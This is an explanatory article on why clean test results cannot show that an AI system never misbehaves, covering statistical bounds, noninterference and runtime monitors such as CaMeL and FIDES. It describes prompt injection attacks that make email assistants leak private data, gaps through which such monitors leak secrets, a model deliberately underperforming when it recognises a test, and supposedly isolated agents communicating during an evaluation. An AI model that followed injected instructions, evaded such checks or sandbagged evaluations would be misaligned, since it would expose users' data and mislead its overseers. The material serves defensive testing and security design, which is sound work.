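# Testing AI systems for the absence of behaviours

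## Why passing tests does not show that a behaviour is absent

Testing for the absence of a behaviour means gathering evidence that an AI system never does a particular thing, such as leaking a password or running a command that its owner has forbidden. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers test the systems before release, and customers and regulators rely on the results. A single occurrence of the behaviour, called a violation, is enough to show that the behaviour is not absent, but a test that finds no violations is much harder to interpret. This problem existed in testing before AI.

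### The asymmetry between presence and absence

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". He drew this conclusion from the example of a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, or about 18 million billion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Testing only a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases.

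The "never" in Dijkstra's remark is slightly too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that when a function has a small, finite set of inputs, testers can try them all, and the tests then do show absence. The argument also concerns a black box, a mechanism that testers judge only by its inputs and outputs. In the lecture text *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra repeated the remark and concluded that programmers must look inside the mechanism and reason about its structure.

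The claim "The system never does X" covers every input and every run. A single violation refutes it, but a clean run shows only that the system did not do X on that run. Suppose a system does X once in every 100,000 tasks on average. A test of 10,000 tasks will find no violations about 90% of the time, but over a million tasks in use, the system should be expected to do X about ten times.

### An email assistant

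A hypothetical assistant reads a user's incoming mail, including mail from strangers. It holds private data, can send messages, and can call tools, which are ordinary programs that the model invokes by writing a request. It will handle one million tasks in its service life. Its developer wants to claim that it never sends private data to an outsider, never executes a forbidden tool call, and never gives medical dosing advice.

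The language model is only one component of such a product. The whole arrangement of model and surrounding software is the pipeline. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, built a simulated email assistant for a public attack contest, with a mailbox search, a model, a tool for sending mail and several defences. A commercial version would look something like this:

| Part of the pipeline | What it does | Model or ordinary code |
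|---|---|---|
| Mailbox search | Fetches messages relevant to the request | Usually ordinary code, sometimes with a model that ranks results |
| Prompt assembly | Joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched messages into one text | Ordinary code |
| Language model | Reads that text and writes a reply or a tool request | Model |
| Attack filter | Flags suspicious messages | Often a model |
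| Permission check | Allows or refuses each tool request | Ordinary code |
| Tools and logs | Send mail, open files, record what happened | Ordinary code |

A forbidden tool call has to pass through ordinary code before it takes effect, whereas the model writes dosing advice directly in its reply. Disclosing private data falls between the two, because code can easily read the recipient's address, but judging whether a paragraph reveals something private requires understanding what it means.

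### Why a language model is harder to test than a multiplier

The multiplier at least had a known set of inputs. A fifty-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can be any of 10²⁰⁰ sequences. Most of these are gibberish, but nobody can list the ones that matter.

A language model can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, because the software normally picks each token at random from the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models flipped between refusing and complying on repeated runs of the same prompt. The flip rate averaged 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0, the most stable setting. A single run misclassified 7.6% of prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some harmful outputs appear only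 after thousands of samples of one request.

Small changes in wording can also affect results. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) compared how often models refused a set of harmful requests and altered versions of the same requests. On the altered versions, the refusal rate dropped from 67% to 23% for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and from 94% to 75% for o4-mini. The textbook chapter *Limitations* cites swings in accuracy of about five percentage points from layout changes as slight as a different bracket style or an extra space.

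Prompt wording does not always matter this much. On 141 safety items, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributed less than 0.5% of the variance in scores to prompt wording and 43.8% to the panel of three judges. This need not conflict with the larger effect of wording described above, because variance averages over wordings, while a single wording that produces the behaviour disproves a claim that it never occurs. The figure for the judges is arguably more troubling, because every count of violations depends on a detector, meaning the rule, program, person or model that decides whether a run contains a violation.

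Finally, nobody was trying to make the multiplier fail, but anyone can send the assistant an email, and some people will write theirs to cause a violation. They will mainly use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads so that the system follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a note for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces this weakness to the way language models work. Database software can keep commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one sequence of tokens, with no inherent boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. Blocking known attack phrases does not fix this, because attackers can keep rewording them.

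The contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran shows how much a test result can depend on the attacks used. Its 839 participants produced 208,095 distinct attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, had failed on fewer than 5% of attacks in older benchmarks, which typically contain 100 to 1,000 attacks based on fixed templates. It failed on 32% of the contest's attacks. The older figure was accurate, but it measured only resistance to template-based attacks.

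Fixing one violation is rather weak evidence that similar ones are absent, even in products in daily use. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an outsider extract private data by sending an email, without any action by the user. The flaw was fixed before it became public. In December 2026, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three more attacks on the same product, collectively named ReLeak. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, each attack needed only one unread message, Microsoft has patched all three, and no customers are known to have suffered a leak.

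### Chance over inputs and chance over outputs

Two easily confused sources of chance affect any test of such a system. The first is that the model samples its output, so results vary across runs on the same email. The second is that the emails themselves vary. If p(x) is the probability that a run on input x contains a violation, the overall violation rate is the average of p(x) over the input distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in the test or in use.

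Very different assistants can share the same overall rate, such as one in 1,000. An evenly risky assistant might have p(x) = 0.001 for every email, while an assistant with a trigger might have p(x) = 1 for one email in every 1,000 and p(x) = 0 for the rest. Running a single email 5,000 times would expose the evenly risky assistant about 99.3% of the time. It would expose the assistant with a trigger only if the tester had happened to pick a triggering email, which is a one in 1,000 chance. Running 5,000 different emails once each, drawn at random, would expose either assistant about 99.3% of the time. The two assistants also differ for an attacker, who can use a trigger every time after discovering it.

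Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied the corresponding split to the variance of evaluation scores, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the parts across many benchmarks. If A is the result of one run, coded 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the law of total variance gives:

Var(A) = Varₓ(E[A | x]) + Eₓ(Var[A | x])

Wang calls Varₓ(E[A | x]) data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and Eₓ(Var[A | x]) prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question. Both assistants above have a total variance of 0.001 × 0.999, which is all prediction noise for the evenly risky one and all data noise for the one with a trigger. Repeating the same questions averages away prediction noise but not data noise. Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise when comparing pairs of models. Right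 and wrong answers were both common on most of the benchmarks, however, so this finding may not carry over to rare violations.

Some published attack figures show both kinds of chance. VentureBeat reported test results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have passed 98% within 20 attempts, so the attempts did not all have the same independent chance of success. If the breach rate counts scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, roughly a fifth of the scenarios withstood all 200. With safeguards, the rate still reached 57.1%. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that result would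 have been a poor guide to how it performed in the graphical interface.

### Confidence levels and bounds

A test covers only a sample of the possible runs, so its result is an estimate with a range of uncertainty. In *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters examined 360 safety cases and found 13 failures, a rate of 3.61% with a 95% confidence interval from 1.94% to 6.10%. A true rate below 1.94% would produce 13 or more failures less than 2.5% of the time, and a true rate above 6.10% would produce 13 or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. The 95% means that if the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate, not that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

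The lower bound on the violation rate, 1.94%, is safely above zero, which supports the claim that the behaviour is present. Arguing that a behaviour is absent or nearly so requires an upper bound, a rate that the true violation rate does not exceed, at a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. When a test finds no violations, the lower bound is zero, but the upper bound is still above zero however long the test ran.

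A test with no observed failures does not show that the failure rate is zero, though people often read it that way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a test in which no attacks succeeded against a later Anthropic model in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no successful attacks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, so this result is compatible with a rate of up to 2.3%. The same article reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

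### How much a clean result is worth

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) stated the problem earlier and more pessimistically in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Writing about dangerous capabilities, they argued that evaluations can establish lower bounds but not upper bounds, using "bound" more loosely to mean the limit of what a system can do. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several, so the original test had missed an ability the model already had. Barnett and Thiergart added that a model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose, in which case more testing of the same sort would not help.

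Testing can still give some assurance where the danger is misuse by people, because evaluators then need only be better than the attackers at finding what the system can do. The email assistant's developer has some advantages, such as being able to switch off filters and read the logs, but the contest results suggest that a small in-house team should not assume it can find more than several hundred motivated outsiders.

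Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts much of this criticism but denies that it makes clean results worthless. Their value depends on the violation rates being compared. If 520 prompts produce no violations, the odds shift towards a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, which is substantial, but towards 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Applying a clean result to real use also requires enough trials, test inputs that represent the inputs in use, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts tested.

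This seems the better account for frequent failures on ordinary inputs. It does not justify a claim that violations never occur across a million tasks, where even a rate of 0.05% would mean 500 of them. It also gives little assurance about capabilities that testers do not know how to bring out.

### Proof, failed search and statistical bound

A clean test run supports so little by itself that developers have to specify what kind of evidence they are offering. A proof shows whether a violation is possible at all under the stated assumptions. Dijkstra recommended this approach, which covers untested inputs as well as tested ones. Its weakness is that the assumptions may not hold. For example, a proof about the permission check does not cover a tool that bypasses the check.

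A failed search for violations is evidence about whether someone trying to cause one, with the same skill, access and effort, could do so. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed against an unsafe system. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack campaign breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a violation to shift the odds as much when distinguishing a violation rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the campaign breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often, its failure provides no evidence about which kind of system was tested.

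A statistical bound gives a maximum rate for the violation on inputs like those in the test. The developer can multiply that rate by a million tasks to bound the expected number of violations across them. But the bound holds only for the input distribution behind the sample, and an attacker can choose inputs from outside that distribution.

The email assistant's three claims need different mixtures of proof, searches and bounds. The claim about forbidden tool calls is the best candidate for proof, because ordinary code stands between the model's request and the action. David C recommends such deterministic safeguards over trying to keep malicious text away from the model. For dosing advice, the developer will rely mostly on searches and bounds, because the violation consists only of the model's own words. Private data needs all three: code that restricts where mail can go, a determined search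 for ways around it, and a bound on how often the assistant accidentally leaks something in ordinary correspondence.

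## Writing the claim: what counts as a violation, under which inputs, and how often

The claim that the assistant "never sends private data to an outsider" is too vague to test. It leaves open whether the user's free hours on Tuesday are private, whether requesting a web page counts as sending, and whether a single leak in a million tasks would be acceptable. The developer should settle these questions before testing starts, because once the results are in, it is tempting to choose whichever answers let the assistant pass.

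### The six parts of a testable claim

Before asking whether a model leaks a secret, Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, fix the set of prompts, the rule for choosing output tokens, the test that decides whether an output is a leak, and the highest acceptable leak probability. A claim about a product in service also needs a period of use and a definition of one trial, the unit of testing that counts as independent. For the email assistant, the developer might write:

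| Part | Forbidden tool calls | Private data | Dosing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A tool outside the permitted list runs, or a permitted tool runs with forbidden arguments | Private information reaches an outsider without the user's permission | A reply tells someone how much of a medicine to take, or how often |
| Detector | Comparison of the tool log with the permitted list | Search for known secrets in outgoing traffic, plus a model that looks for paraphrases | A model acting as judge, with people checking a sample |
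| Trial | One task | One task for ordinary mail, one whole campaign for attacks | One task |
| Inputs | Every possible input | Ordinary mail, and attackers who can send any email but cannot change the software | Ordinary requests, and users who try to obtain advice |
| Period of use | One million tasks | One million tasks | One million tasks |
| Tolerated risk | None, provided the permission check works as assumed | At most a 1% chance of any leak | At most ten such replies on average |

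Miscounting trials can make a test look much larger than it was. Kaur points out that an attacker who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages are not independent. Kaur also describes an ambiguity in the documentation for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and Anthropic reported harmful responses to four of the prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, but nobody can work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

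Counting leaks involves a similar choice. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* reports both the share of sensitive items that leak and the share of runs with at least one leak. The second figure is the one to use for a claim that the assistant never leaks. If each of 100 runs handles 20 sensitive items and leaks one, the first figure is 5% and the second is 100%.

For ordinary mail, the developer can estimate from past logs how often each kind of message arrives. Frequencies are of little use for attackers, who choose their messages deliberately, so the claim needs to list the attacker's powers instead. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) sorts these into what the attacker can observe, how much control the attacker has over when the model obeys injected instructions, and what an obeyed instruction can do.

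Feng and Stiller's condition is stricter than a limit on the average rate because the leak probability has to stay within the threshold for every prompt in the set. The earlier assistant with a trigger, which always fails on one email in 1,000, would meet an average limit of 0.1% but exceed even a 99% limit applied to each email separately.

### "Never executes": one run is enough to refute it

The claim about forbidden tool calls is a safety property, a technical term for a requirement that some "bad thing" never happens while a program runs. Leslie Lamport introduced the idea informally in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made it precise. They treat a run σ as an infinite sequence of states, and write σᵢ for its first i states. A property P is a safety property if, for every run σ that violates it,

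there is some i such that, for every continuation β, the run σᵢβ also violates P.

The bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. If the assistant deletes a protected file at step 40, the log of those 40 steps is enough to refute the claim that it never deletes one. But no finite log can refute the claim that every request eventually gets an answer, because the answer might still come.

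Safety properties matter here because ordinary software can often enforce them. Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that mechanisms which monitor a running program and stop it just before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. Such a mechanism can use information about what has happened so far, but not about what will happen later or what would have happened with other data.

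One of Schneider's examples is the rule "no Send after FileRead". A mechanism that enforces it needs only two states: it allows everything until the program reads a file, then refuses any attempt to send. Such a mechanism cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a guarantee that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds, because stopping the program does not stop time from passing. It can enforce a ban on certain tool calls if every call has to pass through the permission check.

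### "Never leaks": comparing pairs of runs

Suppose a stranger asks the assistant whether the user is involved in a lawsuit. The assistant replies "I can't discuss that" if the user's files mention one, and "Not that I know of" if they don't. Neither reply quotes any private text, but a stranger who knows this pattern learns the answer either way. To detect the leak, a tester has to compare the reply with what the assistant would have written if the files had been different.

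The strict version of "never leaks" is noninterference, which means that what an observer sees does not depend on the secret data. A test for it compares two runs with the same emails and user request but different private data, and checks whether an outsider would see any difference. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave that name to requirements on a system's whole set of runs. They call such a requirement 2-safety when two finite runs are always enough to show a violation.

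Some secrets take more than two runs to expose. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system splits a secret into k shares and can output one share at a time, so the secret can be revealed by k runs together but not by any single run. An assistant that disclosed one digit of a six-digit reset code in each of six replies would leak the code in the same way, and a detector that examined each reply separately could miss it.

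Random sampling makes the comparison harder, since two runs can differ by chance even when the private data is the same. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) studies a related form of noninterference, in which irrelevant details of a test must not affect its result. One pair of differing results proves a violation if the system is deterministic, but if it samples randomly, the probabilities of the results must stay the same, and the tester has to show statistically that they differ.

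Checking that the same outputs are possible in both cases would not be enough, because their probabilities could still differ. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that picks at random whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. But if the three choices are equally likely, the output matches the secret two-thirds of the time.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) applied a paired test to groups of AI agents. The two runs in each of its 244 pairs differed only in the secret, and no agent disclosed it in either run. A classifier using 33 features of the agents' behaviour distinguished the two runs in each pair with an accuracy only about 6.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. That is mildly reassuring, but a better classifier or a different set of features might distinguish the runs more accurately.

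Full noninterference is too strict for a useful assistant. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability. Its replies depend on a private calendar, so it violates noninterference even though it is doing what the user wants. If the same assistant also sent out a password reset code, that would be a real leak. The claim therefore needs a list of permitted disclosures, and *AgentSecBench* (2026) builds one into its definition, "noninterference with permitted leakage". Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the agent with a version of itself that never obeys injected instructions.

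Many developers will settle for a weaker claim, that no outgoing message contains private data outside the permitted list. This is much easier to test because a single message can refute it, but it does not cover the lawsuit example. Developers can also enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks as a side effect. "No Send after FileRead" does this for data in files, but it also blocks harmless messages.

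### "Never says": banning a string and banning a content

One reply is enough to refute the claim about dosing advice, as with a forbidden tool call, but deciding whether a reply is advice is difficult. Ordinary code can easily check and enforce a ban on a string such as "mg", but that ban would let through "take two of the white tablets before bed" and block an order for laboratory supplies. Banning the advice itself requires judging what the words mean in context, including whether the assistant is recommending a dose or just quoting a doctor's letter that the user asked it to find.

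In experiments, Feng and Stiller planted 16-character secrets in models and searched the outputs for them. Their detector ignored spaces and punctuation and decoded text in one common encoding, so it caught several disguised forms of a secret. Their general definition also allows a detector that counts paraphrases and translations. The guarantee doesn't cover any leak the chosen detector cannot recognise, even one that might be obvious to a human reader.

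Two rates describe a detector's errors:

- The miss rate is the share of real violations that the detector fails to flag.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without a violation that it flags anyway.

Feng and Stiller also tried a detector that flagged any string with the same format as their secrets. Among 26,854 stored outputs, it flagged all 6,426 real leaks, so its miss rate was zero. It also flagged 4,974 of the 20,428 outputs without a leak because they contained a wrong string in that format, so its false-alarm rate was 24%. These false alarms made up 44% of all flags, and that share would be much higher if leaks were rarer. In a million tasks, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and there would probably be no real leaks to flag if the assistant were as safe as its developer hopes.

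People can review false alarms, but they never see missed violations. Any bound on the true violation rate has to account for the miss rate, and a later section explains how to measure it with planted violations.

The claim should define a violation separately from the detector used to find it, because the detector can easily become the definition. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline answers, produces a higher violation rate for the same model. A developer who switched to a more lenient judge between versions could therefore report an improvement even if the assistant had not changed.

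### From a rate per task to a lifetime risk

Let p be the probability of a violation in one task. The probability that the task is clean is 1 − p. If tasks are independent, the probability that N tasks are all clean is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one violation over the whole period is:

Lifetime risk = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When pN is small, this is very close to pN. For one million tasks, it gives:

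| Violation rate per task | Average number of violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1.0% |

To keep the chance of any leak at or below 1%, the developer needs p ≤ 1 − 0.99^(1/1,000,000), or about 1 in 100 million. Tolerating ten dosing replies allows a rate 1,000 times higher.

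Real tasks are not fully independent, since one bad software update could affect thousands of them. However the tasks are related, the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the sum of the tasks' individual chances. An average rate of 1 in 100 million therefore keeps the lifetime risk at or below 1%.

The average must reflect actual use, though, and an attacker who finds a trigger can raise it sharply, which is a good reason to state the risk from attacks per campaign. If the developer expects 100 serious campaigns during the system's service life and tolerates a 1% chance that at least one succeeds, each campaign can have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

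Whoever writes the claim should also specify whether the period of use covers one copy of the product or all of them. If 1,000 customers each had an assistant that handled a million tasks, a rate of one leak per 100 million tasks would mean ten leaks on average, and at least one would be almost certain.

If a claim allows a violation rate above zero, a single violation does not automatically refute it. But one violation in a test of 10,000 tasks would be very strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100 million, because an assistant that met that target would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one in the test.

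### How the costs of error set the standard of evidence

The tolerated risk describes how safe the assistant should be. The developer also has to decide how sure to be of that before release, which depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur derives a rule for this from two possible errors, releasing an unsafe system and delaying an acceptable one. The loss ratio L is the cost of the first divided by the cost of the second. Release makes sense when the expected cost of releasing is no greater than the expected cost of waiting:

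P(unsafe | results) × cost of unsafe release ≤ P(acceptable | results) × cost of needless delay

Rearranged, this means that the odds that the system is unsafe, after testing, must be at most 1/L. Those odds equal the odds before testing, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test results if the system is unsafe divided by their probability if it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio must therefore be no higher than:

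Threshold = 1 / (L × O₀)

Suppose an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a delay and, before testing, the system is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. The threshold is then 1/(100 × 1) = 0.01, so the results must be at least 100 times as probable from an acceptable system as from an unsafe one. If the acceptable violation rate is half the unsafe one, Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean trials for an unsafe rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

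For the email assistant, with an acceptable rate of 1 in 100 million and an unsafe rate of 2 in 100 million, the same formula gives about 460 million tasks without a violation. That is 460 times as many tasks as the assistant will perform in its service life, so ordinary testing can't realistically provide enough evidence on its own.

Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed by lowering the prior odds that the assistant is unsafe. If a proof about the permission check and the design of the mail tool already made the assistant 100 times as likely to be acceptable as unsafe, O₀ would be 0.01 and the threshold would be 1, so release would not require any further evidence. The rule's weakness is that prior odds are partly a matter of judgement, and a developer who wants to release has an incentive to choose favourable ones. The written claim should therefore state the prior odds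 and the loss ratio, with the reasons for both.

### Faults in the specification

Even a well-run test can pass a system that misbehaves if the claim being tested is badly written. One common fault is to leave out a channel through which the violation can occur. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested teams of agents built on older models such as GPT-4o, and defined which private fields each channel was allowed to carry. The final output leaked private data in 27.2% of runs. Including messages between agents and shared memory raised the figure to 68.9%, so an audit of final outputs alone would have missed about three-fifths of the leaking runs.

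In a healthcare example, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then produced a clean appointment confirmation. Whether that counts as a violation depends on the claim. El Yagoubi and colleagues count unnecessary sharing inside the system, while the email assistant's developer is concerned with outsiders. But internal messages often end up in logs, which outsiders may be able to reach. Testers discover this kind of fault when they search every channel for the private data and find it somewhere the claim does not cover.

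The definition of the event can be incomplete in the same way. Schneider warned that a rule against sending works only if "Send" includes every way of sending a message, some of which are buried deep in the system. For the email assistant, that means counting web requests and calendar invitations as well as email.

The claim also needs to state what an attacker can observe, because the same agent can be secure against one attacker and insecure against another. Dongol analyses an agent that may send only a reply whose exact text the user has approved. An attacker who sees the contents and order of messages learns nothing extra from an injected instruction. An attacker who can also time the agent's steps can learn whether a private value matches the approved reply, because the reply goes out one step earlier when they match.

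Other faults come from details that nobody thought to write down. Bounite and Iklassov studied a benchmark of 400 attack cases in which a random seed, unrelated to the attacks, affected the order in which an agent saw its tools. Changing the seed changed up to 17% of an agent's individual results. Sorting the tools in one direction rather than the other raised the attack success rate by up to 19 percentage points. In Feng and Stiller's experiments, one planted secret leaked when prompts ran in batches but not when they ran one at a time. Testers can find these details by changing something supposedly irrelevant and rerunning the test. If the detail matters, they should either keep it constant in the product and include it in the claim, or vary it across trials.

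Finally, the claim has to specify how to count runs that fail. Bounite and Iklassov found that when the server rejected every request, the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%, because it counted each rejected run as a failed attack. They recommend recording such runs as inconclusive. In 69% of the attacks that one defence stopped on one agent, the agent called no tools, so it might have resisted the attack or just stopped working. A permission check that refused every call would pass any test for forbidden calls, so the developer also has to measure how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes.

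## Making the behaviour impossible in the software around the model

The email assistant's permission check might be a few hundred lines of ordinary code. A developer can state exactly what the check should do, such as never letting the delete tool run, and prove that it does so for every request it could receive. Nobody can specify as exactly how the language model should handle a stranger's email, but the proof doesn't require this because it holds whatever the model outputs.

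A guarantee enforced by the software around the model does not depend on the model's training or the attacker's skill. Attack filters and training against prompt injection only make successful attacks rarer. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

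A runtime monitor is trusted, ordinary software that allows or refuses each action the model requests. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes how one works. When the model requests a tool call, the monitor holds the call, calculates what state the system would be in afterwards, and checks that state against a policy. If the policy allows it, the tool runs. Otherwise the monitor blocks the call and sends the model an explanation so that it can try something else. Proofs about a monitor rely on complete mediation, meaning that every tool call must go through the monitor.

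### Removing tools, restricting arguments and isolating execution

The strongest measure is to withhold the tool. An assistant without a delete tool cannot delete files, whatever the model writes. Withholding data works the same way, since an email cannot get the assistant to reveal medical records it has no access to. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent that can read an inbox and fetch web pages leaks private data, but it would be safe with only one of those abilities.

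Restricting an agent in this way makes it less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses designs that trade an agent's ability to solve arbitrary tasks for security. The email assistant has to read strangers' mail, use private data and send messages, so its developer can remove only the tools it doesn't need for those tasks.

A less drastic measure is to keep a tool but restrict its arguments. Code can require a recipient to be in the user's contacts, or a folder name to be one of five. This limits how much an attacker can convey through the argument. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no value and about 2.3 bits for five folders, while free text has no such limit.

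An agent's request can leak a little information even when its arguments are harmless. Dongol describes an agent that is allowed to fetch only one web address, a newsletter's. The request contains nothing private, but whether the agent makes it can depend on a secret, so someone who can observe the request may learn one bit of information about that secret. Twenty such leaks could be enough to reveal a six-digit code.

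Isolating execution means running the assistant where it cannot reach other programs, files or networks except through a few permitted channels. This can contain actions that the monitor's author did not anticipate, but it is coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible email. The isolation may also be weaker than its designers believe. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation communicated with one another, according to an August 2026 report by the evaluator METR.

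### Revoking tools before untrusted content arrives

A monitor can also let an agent use a tool until the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol calls this a fence. Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a trusted planner fixes the steps: look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary. The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task doesn't need. The email contains an injected instruction to send the account number to an attacker in a web request.

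| Event | Without a fence | With a fence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the account number | The web tool is available | The web tool is available |
| The agent reads the email | The web tool stays available | The monitor revokes the web tool |
| The model follows the injected instruction | The attacker receives the account number | The monitor refuses the request |
| The agent continues with its plan | Alice gets her summary | Alice gets her summary |

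The model follows the malicious instruction in both cases, but with the fence nothing reaches the attacker.

The restriction has to be in place by the time the agent first reads untrusted content. Dongol compares three agents that lock their Send tool at different points. The first reads an untrusted email and then a secret before locking the tool, so the model can send the secret before the lock takes effect. The second locks the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret. This protects the new secret, but the agent's memory may already contain private data from an earlier session, which the model can send before the lock takes effect. The third locks the tool before reading the email, so the model can't send anything after reading it.

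This is a serious restriction for an email assistant, which often has to read a message and then answer it. Restoring the Send tool after each message isn't safe if the model's context, the text it is working from, still contains an earlier malicious email. The monitor can safely restore the tool when the model starts a fresh session, but only if no untrusted content carries over. A long-term memory feature can carry such content over, as in a reported attack on ChatGPT that Dongol reconstructs. The remedy is to treat the stored memory as untrusted too.

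Alternatively, the user can approve messages. If Alice approves only the use of the Send tool, an injected call can use up that approval by sending private data, and her own reply never goes out. If she approves the exact text, the injected call can send only that text, which leaves just the timing leak described earlier. But people who are constantly asked for approval tend to start accepting everything. Willison notes that CaMeL's designers acknowledge this problem in their own system.

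### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

Data labels let an assistant keep using its tools after it has read untrusted content. Ordinary software labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and checks the labels at each tool call.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines labels with an earlier two-model design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. In that design, a privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text, and the privileged model refers to its results by name without seeing their contents.

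Under this arrangement an injected instruction cannot add a tool call, but it can still corrupt a result. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes could make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant would still follow the correct plan, but it would send the document to that address instead of Bob's.

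CaMeL addresses this by tracking where the address came from. If the user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder, it works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts an email address. The interpreter labels the address untrusted as well, because it came from the email.
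4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the recipient against a policy. It sends the message if the policy recognises the address as trusted, and otherwise can ask the user.

The protection covers only the information flows that the software tracks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found two gaps in CaMeL. First, its interpreter updates a variable's label only on the branch of the program that runs, so a value still labelled public can reveal that a secret made the program skip the other branch. Second, the loop that retries a failed program is outside the interpreter. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret. One attempt would reveal only one bit, but repeated attempts could eventually reveal the whole secret.

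*Operationalizing CaMeL* also argues that features inherited from Python make the programs hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a language designed for security. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison is nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to do this.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that adds similar checks to the more common kind of agent, which chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result carries the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

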